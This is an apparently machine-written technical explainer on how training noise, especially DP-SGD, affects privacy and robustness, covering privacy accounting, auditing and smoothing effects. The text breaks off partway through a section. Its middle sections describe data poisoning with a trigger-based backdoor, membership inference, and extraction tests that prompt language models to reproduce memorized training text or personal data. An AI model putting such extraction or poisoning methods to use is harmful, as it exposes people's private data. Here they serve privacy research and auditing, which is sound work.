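# How noise added during training affects a model's robustness and privacy

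## What is training noise, and what do privacy and robustness mean?

Training noise is randomness that enters a machine-learning model during training. A model such as a neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets using a collection of examples. A loss function measures how wrong the model's output is on each example. The gradient of the loss, a list with one entry per weight, gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, draws a small random batch of examples, averages their gradients, moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction, and repeats this thousands of times.

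People add noise during training for two reasons. The older one is to improve accuracy on new data. Noise makes examples harder to memorize by changing them slightly each time the model trains on them. *Navigating Noise* (Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues, 2023) traces the practice to 1991, when Sietsma and Dow trained networks on inputs with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. The newer reason is to protect privacy. Networks can memorize details of individual records, such as credit card numbers, and the right amount of noise hides what any one record contributed.

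### Where the noise enters

In the formulas below, x is an input, y its label, θ the weights, g the gradient of a batch, and z a fresh random draw with mean zero.

| Place | Formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | x′ = x + z | The model trains on a blurred copy of the example |
| Weights | θ′ = θ + z | The model computes its loss with jittered weights |
| Gradients | g′ = g + z | Each training step goes somewhat astray |
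| Labels | y′ = y with probability 1 − p, otherwise a random other label | Some examples carry a wrong answer |
| Vote counts | winner = the label j with the largest nⱼ + zⱼ | Noise can tip a close vote |

In the last row, nⱼ is the number of models that vote for label j. PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles) has models trained on separate parts of the data vote on labels, then trains another model on the winning labels.

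Ferianc and colleagues also count dropout, which switches off random units inside the network, and MixUp, which blends two examples together with their labels. They distinguish this injected noise from errors already in the data, such as a photograph of a cat labeled "dog". When they compared the methods, the best one depended on the task. Dropout did well on text, and Gaussian noise did well on regression with tabular data. They left adversarial attacks to future work, so the comparison covers only ordinary accuracy and calibrated confidence. The survey *Harnessing the Power of Noise* (2024) likewise treats noise on weights and gradients mainly as a way to reduce overfitting. In speech recognition, for instance, adding Gaussian noise to the weights of recurrent networks reduced their errors on new data.

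*How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a guide for practitioners, gives the rule of thumb that privacy is harder to protect the closer to the raw data one adds the noise. A noisy dataset has to stay safe under every possible use, including reading the records one by one, and that usually takes far too much noise. Adding noise to the finished weights requires working out how far a single record can move them, and the mathematics for that exists only for fairly simple models. For deep networks, adding noise to the gradients is the practical compromise.

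### The noise that minibatches already cause

SGD is noisy before anyone injects anything, because each batch is a random sample. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD*, write the batch gradient as the gradient over all n examples plus a sampling error with mean zero. For a batch of b examples drawn with replacement, the covariance of that error is

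C(θ) = (1/b) · [ (1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ − ḡḡᵀ ],

where gᵢ is the gradient of example i and ḡ the average over all examples. In words: the error is large when the examples disagree about where the weights should go, and it shrinks as the batch grows.

Injected Gaussian noise behaves differently from sampling error. Sander, Sylvestre and Durmus (2024), in *Implicit Bias in Noisy-SGD*, note that sampling error moves the weights only along combinations of the examples' gradients and vanishes once the model fits every example perfectly. The Gaussian noise used for privacy acts equally in all directions and never vanishes. In their runs on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the effect of sampling error persisted even though the injected noise was larger in magnitude than the gradient. Small batches still gave better models than large ones at the same level of injected noise. Comparing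 a privately trained model with an ordinary one trained at another batch size therefore changes both the injected noise and the sampling error.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a promise about a training algorithm. Call the algorithm M and the training set D. Because M makes random choices, M(D) is a random model. Two datasets D and D′ are neighbours if one is a copy of the other with a single record added or removed. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outcomes,

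Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

S can be any outcome an outsider might care about, such as "models that complete Alice's card number". Suppose its probability is 1% when Alice's record is absent, and δ is negligible. Including her record can raise that probability to at most 1.1% with ε = 0.1, and to about 2.7% with ε = 1. With ε = 10, the factor in the bound is roughly 22,000, so the inequality permits almost any probability. Ponomareva and colleagues nonetheless report that deep learning practitioners commonly accept ε up to 10, and they argue that even a weak finite guarantee is worth having.

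The other parameter, δ, allows for failure of the guarantee. In the worst case, each record has a probability δ of being fully exposed, so the expected number of exposures among n records is δn. The usual advice is therefore to keep δ far below 1/n. With 60,000 records and δ = 10⁻⁶, the expected number is 0.06. In some papers, neighbouring datasets differ by the replacement of a record instead of its addition or removal. That guarantee is about twice as strong at the same ε, so ε values under the two definitions aren't directly comparable.

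Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal stress in *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) that differential privacy is a property of the algorithm, not the dataset. Nobody can determine ε by inspecting a trained model's weights. They add that an algorithm without randomness can satisfy the definition only in trivial cases, one of which is useful below. Post-processing the algorithm's output without going back to the data leaves ε and δ unchanged.

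### One step of DP-SGD

Differentially private SGD (DP-SGD) is the usual way to train a deep network under this definition. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, Chu and colleagues, 2016) brought it to neural networks, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a paper on verifying private training on older graphics processors, still describes essentially the same step. The user chooses a clipping norm C, a noise multiplier σ, a learning rate η and an expected batch size B. One step then runs as follows.

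1. Draw a batch, letting each of the N training records in with probability B/N, independently of the others.
2. For each record i in the batch, compute its own gradient gᵢ.
3. Clip each gradient: ḡᵢ = gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖). A gradient longer than C shrinks to length C, and a shorter one passes unchanged.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise z, with standard deviation σC in every coordinate, and divide by the batch size: g̃ = (Σ ḡᵢ + z)/B.
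6. Update the weights: θ ← θ − ηg̃.

Clipping ensures that one record moves the sum of the gradients by at most C, and the noise is scaled to C to match. Without clipping, as *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) explains, a single example could change the batch gradient by any amount, and no fixed amount of noise could hide that change. Clipping also slows training. Ordinary software computes the gradient of a whole batch at once, but DP-SGD needs a separate gradient for every record, so an epoch (one pass through the data) takes 10 to 30 times as long. Privacy accounting adds up the privacy loss over all the steps to give ε for the whole run.

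With a clipping threshold of C = 1, a noise multiplier of σ = 1.3 and a batch size of B = 250, clipping shrinks a gradient of length 4 to length 1. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) used settings in this range on images of handwritten digits. After the division by 250, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of 0.0052. In a network with a million weights, that adds up to a noise vector of length about 5.2, while the average of the 250 clipped gradients has length at most 1, so the step is mostly noise. Training still makes progress because the noise points in a new random direction at each step and largely cancels out, while the gradients keep pointing in roughly the same direction.

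Clipping changes SGD separately from the noise, and it can shift the average gradient away from its true direction. A difference between a DP-SGD model and an ordinary one may therefore come from the clipping or the noise. To separate the two effects, Sander and colleagues removed the clipping and kept the noise, and found that small batches still had an advantage.

### Attacks on inputs and attacks on training data

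An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. A standard example is a small sticker that makes a self-driving car mistake a stop sign for a yield sign. Researchers mostly measure the size of the change α with a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the ℓ0 count is the number of pixels that differ. The sticker is small only by the ℓ0 count, because it changes few pixels but changes them a lot.

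Definitions differ on what counts as success for the attacker. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, call a model f robust at x to attacks of size L if f(x + α) = f(x) for every α with norm up to L. A model that labels every input "cat" meets this definition even where the label is wrong. Robust accuracy also requires correct labels. It is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack of a stated size. A weak attack misses adversarial examples that a stronger one would find, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on accuracy under the worst-case attack of that size.

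Other attackers target the training data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies training records, either to make the model worse overall or to make it fail on a few chosen targets. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that uses a trigger. For example, the attacker might put a small yellow square on some training images and label them all "speed limit". The finished model then behaves normally except on signs with a yellow square, which it labels "speed limit". Backdoors are the only attacks in the NIST taxonomy that require control of both training data and test inputs. Privacy attacks happen after training, when an outsider queries the finished model. The standard one is membership inference, which means guessing whether a given record was in the training set.

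### A changed record and a changed input

Differential privacy and adversarial robustness have similar definitions. Both require that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. Pinot, Yger and colleagues (2019) show in *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples* that suitably general versions of the two definitions are the same if one doesn't specify what the inputs are or how to measure distance between them. Researchers can therefore apply tools from either field to the other.

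Privacy is about how much the distribution over trained models shifts when one record in the training set changes. For robustness, the trained model stays fixed, and what matters is how much its output changes when its input does. Lecuyer and colleagues used the mathematics the two share to build a defence that treats an image's pixels like the rows of a database and adds noise inside the network when it makes a prediction. They called this "completely different and orthogonal" to protecting the training set.

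A tiny learner makes the gap plain:

- Ignore the training data D. Always return h(x) = 1 if the whole-number part of 1000x is even, and 0 if it is odd.
- Then M(D) = M(D′) = h for all D and D′, so ε = 0 and δ = 0, yet a shift of 0.001 in x flips the answer.

This function is perfectly private, but anybody can fool it. It is also useless, so a sceptic could fairly object that no one would train it. Post-processing gives a more convincing example. Someone could take an accurate image classifier trained with DP-SGD and alter it to give a wrong answer whenever the top-left pixel has one particular brightness that rarely occurs there in natural images. The alteration doesn't use the training data, so ε and δ stay the same. Test accuracy barely changes, but an attacker can now make the model misclassify any image by changing one pixel.

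A model can also be robust without being private. For example, if a training algorithm returns a constant function whose value is the salary in the dataset's first record, changing the input never changes the output, but every output reveals that salary.

So no theorem can derive robustness against changed inputs from the definition of differential privacy alone. If private training does make models harder to fool, the reason must be how clipping and noise affect the particular functions that SGD finds, which has to be studied partly by experiment. Not all the evidence shows a benefit. *Augment then Smooth* (Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues, 2023) describes privacy and robustness as conflicting aims, since clipping and noise slow training and can make decision boundaries rougher. The privacy guarantee does apply directly to poisoning, because poisoning changes the training set, at least while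 the attacker controls few records.

Three questions remain open at this point. Does training noise smooth the learned function, so that nearby inputs get similar outputs? Does it provide certificates (proofs that no change to an input up to a given size can alter the prediction), as randomized smoothing does by taking a vote over noisy copies of the input? And do the answers still hold when the noise is added to vote counts, as in PATE, rather than to gradients?

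## How does noise in training protect the training data?

DP-SGD makes it hard to tell from the finished model whether a record was in the training set. It combines clipping with noise because neither gives a privacy guarantee alone.

### Why noise needs clipping

How much noise a computation needs depends on its sensitivity, meaning the furthest that adding or removing one record can move the result. For a function f of the dataset,

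Δ = max ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖ over all neighbouring D and D′.

Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal give the classic method for releasing f(D) once, which is to add Gaussian noise with standard deviation Δ·√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, where Δ is the sensitivity of f. The noise grows in proportion to Δ, so a computation with unlimited sensitivity would need unlimited noise.

Ordinary gradients have unlimited sensitivity. Take a model with one weight w that predicts y as wx, with squared error as its loss. One record's gradient is then 2(wx − y)x. At w = 1, a record with x = 2 and y = 1 has a gradient of 4. If a typo changes x to 2,000, the gradient is almost 8 million. Noise with a standard deviation of 1.1 is too small to hide that record's presence in the batch from anyone who sees the noisy sum. Noise in the tens of millions would hide it, but would also obscure every other record's contribution, and a record with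 x = 20,000 would still stand out. This is why the method in *Scaling up Differentially Private Deep Learning with Fast Per-Example Gradient Clipping* (2020) clips each record's gradient before adding noise.

Because clipping caps each record's contribution at C, the noise multiplier σ is the amount of noise relative to the largest possible contribution. Abadi and colleagues point out that people often clip gradients for reasons unrelated to privacy, and then clipping the batch average is usually enough. For privacy, it is better to clip each record's gradient before averaging. If only the average is clipped, a single extreme record could reverse it, moving it by up to 2C, whereas clipping each record first limits the movement to C/B, where B is the batch size. With batches of 600, clipping only the average would require 1,200 times as much noise for the same privacy.

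Clipping without noise also fails to protect the data. An attacker who knows every record except Alice's can compute the clipped sum with and without her record, then check which one matches the released sum. Even a difference in the sixth decimal place reveals whether her record was included. Because one particular outcome has probability 1 with Alice's record and 0 without it, no finite ε satisfies the definition of differential privacy.

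The clipping bound C is a worst case, and many records could never move the model that far. *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) uses formal verification to compute how far the weights could move if some records changed, and sets the noise accordingly. At small ε, this method beat DP-SGD on handwritten digits and film reviews when both methods used the same batch size and learning rate. It works for fewer kinds of model than DP-SGD does.

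### How the cost adds up

A training run repeats the noisy step thousands of times, and each step leaks a little information about the training data. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) gives a convenient way to add up these leaks using one number, μ. Training has privacy level μ if working out from the model whether Alice's record was in the training data is at least as hard as telling two bell curves apart from a single draw. Both curves have standard deviation 1, with one centred at 0 and the other at μ.

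A step that certainly uses Alice's record has a privacy loss of μ = 1/σ. The squares of the losses add over several steps, so T such steps have a total loss of √T/σ. In a run with 60,000 records, batches of 600, a noise multiplier of σ = 1.1 and 6,000 steps, each record enters 60 batches on average. If the attacker knew which 60 batches might hold Alice's record, the total loss would be √60/1.1, or about 7.0, and the attacker could correctly guess whether her record was in the training data more than 99.9% of the time.

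Random sampling rescues the guarantee. DP-SGD draws each batch at random and keeps the draw secret, so at any given step there is only a 1 in 100 chance that Alice's record played any part. *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) derives an approximation from the central limit theorem, the result that many small random effects add up to a bell curve:

μ ≈ (B/n) · √(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)),

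where n is the number of records. For the example:

- B/n = 600/60,000 = 0.01
- e^(1/1.21) − 1 = 1.285
- √(6,000 × 1.285) = 87.8
- μ ≈ 0.01 × 87.8 = 0.88

If Alice is equally likely to be in the training data or not, the best strategy is to guess "present" whenever the draw is above μ/2. This strategy is right with probability Φ(μ/2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Here that is Φ(0.44), or 67%.

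An average can hide a few badly exposed people, so we also need to consider a cautious attacker, who wrongly labels very few non-members as members. *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) gives the smallest possible share of members that an attacker misses as Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ), where α is the share of non-members wrongly labelled as members. At α = 0.1%, the attacker misses at least 98.7% of members.

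To convert μ to the usual parameters, one solves

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

For δ = 10⁻⁵, ε ≈ 3.77. At this ε, the first term is 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ and the second is 4.8 × 10⁻⁵, so their difference is 1.0 × 10⁻⁵, which matches δ.

That ε alone gives a much looser cap than 67%. The error-rate limits in Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal's survey imply that (ε, δ)-privacy caps the attacker's accuracy at (e^ε + δ)/(1 + e^ε), which is 97.7% here. Both caps hold for the same run, but the 67% cap is tighter because it uses the whole curve of (ε, δ) guarantees rather than the single point (3.77, 10⁻⁵). An ε from DP-SGD therefore tends to overstate how well an attacker can do on average.

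The same formula shows how the settings trade off.

| Change to the example | μ | Best possible accuracy at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 67% |
| 12,000 steps | 1.24 | 73% |
| Batches of 1,200 | 1.76 | 81% |
| Noise multiplier of 2.2 | 0.37 | 57% |
| Noise multiplier of 0.55 | 3.97 | 98% |

Doubling the batch size doubles μ, but it also halves the noise in the average gradient, so large batches can still be worthwhile. Halving the noise multiplier weakens privacy far more, since it more than quadruples μ here.

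The central-limit formula gives good estimates of the privacy loss, but not a proven upper limit. Published guarantees come from accounting software, which tracks the loss over the training steps more carefully. The first such accounting method for deep learning was Abadi and colleagues' moments accountant.

The privacy benefit of sampling also depends on the batches staying secret, which isn't always possible. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google trains models for Gboard, its Android keyboard. The operator can see which encrypted uploads go into each round, so Google claims no benefit from sampling and instead spreads out each device's participation. For one English model, the new system cut the maximum number of times a device took part in 5,000 rounds from 8 to 3. The noise multiplier needed for the same privacy fell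 from 9.54 to 5.16.

### How much leaks in practice

A proved ε is an upper bound on leakage. Researchers audit their own training algorithms by attacking them to find out how close real leakage comes to that bound. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, trained models many times on a dataset with k planted records and many times on the dataset without them, then tried to tell the two groups of models apart. If some outcome has probability p₀ in one group and p₁ in the other, ε must be at least ln(p₀/p₁)/k (ignoring δ). The number of runs limits the lower bound an audit can prove. With 500 runs per group, one planted record and 99% confidence, even an attacker who never makes a mistake cannot prove a lower bound on ε above 4.54.

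The first audit by Jagielski and colleagues shows how a weak attack can miss a lack of privacy. They planted ordinary backdoor records in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and trained with clipping but no noise. The true ε was therefore infinite, but the audit's lower bound on it was never above 0.11, because clipping had weakened the attack without guaranteeing any privacy. They then aimed the planted records in the direction in which the training data varies least, so that their effect would be detectable even after clipping. Against DP-SGD, the improved attack demonstrated leakage within a factor of about 10 of the proven upper bound.

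Part of that remaining gap arises because the attacker in Jagielski and colleagues' test saw only the finished model, while the proofs for DP-SGD allow for an attacker who sees every noisy update. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker that view in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023), the measured leakage nearly matched the ceiling, even on natural datasets. It would therefore be unwise to treat a large ε as safe on the assumption that the proofs overstate leakage. Protection against someone who sees only the final model may well be better than the ceiling implies, but nobody has proved by how much.

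*LLM-CEG* (2026) reports a membership-inference advantage of at most 0.10 against three private language models, with ε between 0.5 and 8. Advantage usually means the share of members the attacker identifies minus the share of non-members it wrongly labels as members, so 0.10 corresponds to 55% accuracy when members and non-members are equally common. The measured protection was the same at ε = 8 as at ε = 0.5, although differential privacy limits the advantage to about 0.24 at ε = 0.5 and to almost 1 at ε = 8. The attack was probably too weak to detect a difference. The private models also predicted text better than the non-private baseline, which suggests that the baseline had overfitted.

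Extraction is a more tangible test, in which the attacker gives a language model the start of a training passage and checks whether the model continues it word for word. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, tested a billion-parameter model of the same name that Google trained from scratch with DP-SGD. They sampled about a million training passages, gave the model 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from each, and compared the next 50 it produced with the original. They detected no memorization, even when they counted continuations that differed from the original by up to 10%. Every non-private model in the Gemma family showed some memorization.

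The passages that models memorize tend to be ones that occur many times, so Diwan, Wang and Alabi suspected that a random sample would mostly miss them. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, they therefore tested 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection. The table gives the share that each model completed exactly on the first try.

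| Model | Private training | Exact completions |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | Yes | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | No | 10.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | No | 10.9% |
| Gemma 7B | No | 13.6% |

With five tries per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%. In one case it produced the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a random-looking string that no model could work out from context.

The two results are consistent with each other and with the guarantee. VaultGemma's ε applies to one sequence of 1,024 tokens, and repeated sequences count as separate records, so a passage with many copies has far weaker protection. Google's data mixture could include the same document up to seven times. Diwan and colleagues couldn't check which passages VaultGemma had trained on. Gemma 2 2B is also twice VaultGemma's size, and larger models tend to memorize more. Llama is closer in size but was trained with a different recipe. The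 reduction of about 30% is therefore only a rough estimate of how much the noise protected repeated text.

Diwan and colleagues also tried 200 short prompts such as "Email address of {name} is" and confirmed that two of the answers contained real personal information. They caution that, without access to the training data, this isn't evidence of memorization.

### Noise added for other reasons

Noisy inputs, dropout and weight noise don't limit how much one record can affect the model, so they provide no differential privacy guarantee. They may still reduce leakage in practice. Membership inference works largely because models overfit, which makes their loss lower on training examples than on new ones. Narrowing this gap gives the attacker less information, and *ML-Leaks* (Salem et al., 2018) proposed dropout as a defence for this reason. But narrowing the average gap helps typical records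 most. An unusual record that the model can fit only by memorizing it may stay exposed, and unusual records are often the sensitive ones.

The sampling error of plain SGD gives little assurance of privacy either. Jagielski and colleagues cite a 2019 heuristic argument that SGD is differentially private without added noise, but with values of ε such as 13.01. An ε that large would allow one record to multiply the probability of an outcome by about 450,000.

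Leakage can also fall without added noise. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues found that memorization declined over successive generations of non-private Gemma models, which they attribute to changes in architecture and training recipe. A lower extraction rate in a model trained with noise is therefore not enough to show that the noise caused the reduction.

Adversarial training can make privacy worse. It trains the model on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered in the most damaging way the trainer can find rather than at random. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, found that this can make image classifiers more vulnerable to membership inference than ordinary training. A plausible reason is that adversarial training pushes the model to give the right answer throughout a small region around each training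 image. The model would then fit those regions more closely than the regions around new images, and an attacker can look for that difference. Adversarial training makes the output more stable when an input changes, but it can also make the model depend more on each training record.

### Privately trained language models in 2025 and 2026

Recent private language models differ in ε and in what their guarantees cover. The table also includes a fine-tuning experiment from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026).

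| Model | Guarantee | Unit of privacy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B, trained from scratch | ε ≤ 2.0, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Sequence of 1,024 tokens | 11.2% on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, against 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B |
| Gboard English model | zCDP of 0.215 | Device | No clear change in typing speed or corrections |
| GPT-J 6B, fine-tuned on Wikipedia | ε = 8 or 16 | Sequence of 512 tokens | 31.6% or 33.8% of claims correct on AI topics, against 37.7% without privacy |

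The Gboard figure uses zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), another scale on which smaller means more private. For Gaussian noise, ignoring any privacy gained from sampling, μ is the square root of twice the zCDP value. That gives μ ≈ 0.66, which means that someone guessing at even odds whether a device took part would be right at most 63% of the time. For the previous production model, which had a zCDP of 0.641, the limit was 71%. Daly and colleagues tested the new model in a live experiment with 3.5 million devices in each group and found no clear loss of usefulness despite the stronger privacy. But keyboard prediction is a modest task, and the largest model they had trained this way had 10 million parameters.

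A device is also a more meaningful unit to protect than a sequence, because people care about everything they typed, not just one passage. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) calls the user a natural unit when the data is already stored on separate devices. Web text isn't divided by user, so VaultGemma's sequence-level guarantee is much weaker than ε = 2 suggests for someone whose address appears on thirty web pages.

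Developers can keep the noise tolerable by training at large scale, as they did with VaultGemma. Its noise multiplier is only 0.61, and its batches hold about 518,000 sequences. Across all billion weights, the noise in the average gradient has a length of about 0.04 times the clipping norm, compared with 5.2 times in the digit-recognition example, which used batches of 250. VaultGemma's large batches needed a lot of hardware (2,048 of Google's TPU chips), and the model is still only about as capable as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. Gemma 3 also has a newer training recipe, so privacy accounts for only part of the gap in the table.

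In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models of 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels and used the results to predict how best to allocate a given amount of computing. At 10²² operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, while the best non-private one has about 10 billion. Past a certain point, extra computing barely helps unless ε or the number of records also grows. They estimate that training a billion-parameter model optimally could take data from a billion people, with ε around 10.

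Private models are less accurate partly because they learn fewer rare facts. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on 20,000 randomly chosen Wikipedia articles, plus 355 on science and AI that were added to Wikipedia after GPT-J's original training data ended. They then had the model write articles from the titles of those 355, and an automated checker compared the claims with the real articles. At ε = 8, the model did no better on AI topics than before fine-tuning. The differences between the private and non-private models were statistically significant except on AI topics at ε = 16, where human raters still found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles. The noise had flattened the model's predictions, making wrong words more likely, so the model often invented a fact where it had failed to learn one.

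In further tests, a fact had to recur several times in the training data before a private model learned it. Diwan and colleagues found that private text also leaked when it recurred several times. DP-SGD suppresses whatever appears in few records and lets the model learn what appears in many, whether it is a useful fact or a secret.

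## Does training noise smooth the learned function?

The usual measure of a function's smoothness is the local Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change near a given input. A small constant limits how much an attacker can change the output by slightly changing the input, so noise that lowers the constant should make a model harder to fool. Whether noise lowers it depends on where the noise is added.

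A linear model, which predicts y as w·x, shows the difference. Its Lipschitz constant is ‖w‖, the length of the weight vector, everywhere. The table shows how Gaussian noise with variance s² in each coordinate changes the expected squared error.

| Noise on | Average effect on the loss | Effect on the slope ‖w‖ |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Adds s²‖w‖² | Shrinks it |
| Weights | Adds s²‖x‖² | None |
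| Gradients | Adds no penalty | Tends to increase it where the data leave w free |

### Noise on the inputs

With x + z in place of x, the squared error becomes

(w·x + w·z − y)² = (w·x − y)² + 2(w·x − y)(w·z) + (w·z)².

Averaging over z removes the middle term, because z has mean zero, and turns the last term into s²‖w‖². Training on noisy inputs therefore minimizes

(w·x − y)² + s²‖w‖²

on average. This is ridge regression, a standard method that penalizes large weights.

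Suppose two features are always identical in the training data and y equals their common value. Any weights that sum to 1 then fit perfectly, including (3, −2) and (0.5, 0.5). With s² = 0.01, the penalty is 0.13 for the first pair and 0.005 for the second, so the second has the lower expected loss under noisy training. An attacker who raises one feature by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1 changes the (3, −2) model's output by 0.5 but doesn't change the other model's output.

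The smoothing reduces accuracy somewhat. With a single feature of variance 1 and a true slope of 1, noise with s = 0.5 gives a best slope of 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so the model is less sensitive to its input than it should be.

In 1995, Christopher Bishop proved a more general version. For small noise, training on noisy inputs is equivalent to Tikhonov regularization, which means adding a penalty on rough functions to the loss. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, extended the analysis to noise added inside the network, at every layer except the last. For a loss of half the squared error, the main part of the penalty is

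R = ½ Σₖ σₖ² · (average of ‖Jₖ(x)‖² over the training examples),

where σₖ² is the variance of the noise at layer k, and Jₖ(x) holds the slopes of the output with respect to that layer's values. Layer 0 is the input. For a linear model with noise on the inputs alone, R is the ridge term again.

Penalizing slopes also penalizes high frequencies, because the slope of a sine wave grows in proportion to its frequency. Its squared slope is 100 times as large at frequency 50 as at frequency 5. Camuto and colleagues trained six-layer networks to reproduce sums of sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The networks trained with noise learned functions that had less high-frequency content than those learned without it. The effect was strongest in the layers nearest the output, because the slopes of those layers appear in more of the terms in R.

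R leaves out higher-order terms, so Camuto and colleagues checked how much these terms matter. R was larger than the remainder for every batch they tried at the start of training, and it stayed larger through the first 100 steps. When they trained networks with R added to the loss instead of using noise, the test loss on photographs of house numbers followed nearly the same course as it did with noise. Input and layer noise therefore smooths the function, and R describes most of that effect.

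This protection is limited. In classification, the penalty on each slope is weighted by p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to a class. That weight is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the penalty nearly disappears where the model is confident. The penalty also applies only near the training examples, so the function can still be steep elsewhere.

Random noise is also a much weaker test than an attack. A 32 × 32 pixel colour image consists of 3,072 numbers. Noise with s = 0.1 has a total length of about 5.5, but moves the image only about 0.1 along any one direction chosen in advance. An attacker can put the whole change into the direction that moves the output most. A model can therefore be robust to random noise of length 5.5 and still fail on a deliberate change of length 1.

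### Noise on the weights

With weight noise, training computes the loss at jittered weights θ + z, uses the resulting gradient, and discards the jitter. For small z, a Taylor expansion gives

L(θ + z) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)·z + ½ zᵀHz,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves around θ. On average over z, the middle term vanishes and the last becomes (s²/2)·Tr(H). The trace Tr(H) is the sum of the diagonal entries, a measure of total curvature. Weight noise therefore penalizes sharp minima, where a small change in the weights raises the loss a lot, and favours flat ones.

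For the linear model, H is 2xxᵀ and its trace is 2‖x‖², which gives the s²‖x‖² in the table. Training cannot change x, so this penalty does not affect w. The weights (3, −2) and (0.5, 0.5) from the earlier example have the same penalty, although one model is five times as steep as the other. In a network with several layers, the trace depends on the weights, so weight noise can change which solution training finds.

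In practice, the benefit of plain weight noise has been hard to detect. *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima* (Zhang, Li and Ju, 2023) fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-34, a common image network, on three smaller tasks. The table gives test accuracy with Gaussian noise.

| Training | Aircraft | Indoor scenes | Retinal disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SGD | 59.8% | 76.0% | 61.7% |
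| Plain weight noise | 60.4% | 76.3% | 62.3% |
| Two-sided weight noise | 62.3% | 77.4% | 66.6% |

The gain from plain noise is about half a percentage point, which is within the variation between runs. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the curvature penalty was useful but that randomness obscured its effect. The term ∇L·z averages to zero over many draws, but it can be large in any single draw. Their two-sided method averages the gradients at θ + z and θ − z, which cancels the first-order terms exactly and keeps the curvature terms. Across six image datasets, the method reduced the trace of the Hessian by 15.8% and raised test accuracy by up to 2.4%, but it required twice as much computation as SGD.

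Weight noise can also favour flat regions by making sharp ones unstable. Gradient descent with step size η overshoots if the sharpness, the largest curvature in any direction, is above 2/η. Sharpness tends to rise during training until it hovers around that limit. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (Ghosh, Cong and colleagues, 2025) proves for a bowl-shaped loss that weight noise lowers the limit, and lowers it further when the noise is larger or each step averages over fewer noise draws. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, three types of network settled at lower sharpness and classified new images better when trained with weight noise than without it.

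These gains look more impressive than those from plain noise in fine-tuning, but the baselines differ. Ghosh and colleagues compared weight noise with gradient descent on the full dataset, which has no sampling error. Zhang and colleagues compared it with SGD, whose sampling error may already steer training away from sharp regions, so that adding noise helps less.

### Noise on the gradients

DP-SGD adds its noise after computing the gradient. Since the noise has mean zero, the average step from any given point is

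θ − η(g + average of z) = θ − ηg,

exactly as without noise. No penalty on slope appears, and none on curvature either. The noise does stay in the weights, though, and later steps start from wherever it has left them.

Later gradients undo a change that noise makes to a weight only if the change raises the loss, which depends on the data. With a curvature of 1, a step size of 0.1 and gradient noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the weight fluctuates by about 0.002 around its best value. In pictures of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, so a linear model fits the training data equally well whatever weights it gives them, and later gradients don't undo the noise in those weights.

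Such free weights take a random walk. Suppose a linear model has 10,000 free directions and trains for 1,000 steps with the same step size and noise.

- Each step moves each free weight by about 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.
- Random steps partly cancel, so after 1,000 of them a weight has moved by about 0.001 × √1,000 = 0.032.
- Over 10,000 directions, the total length is about 0.032 × √10,000 = 3.2.

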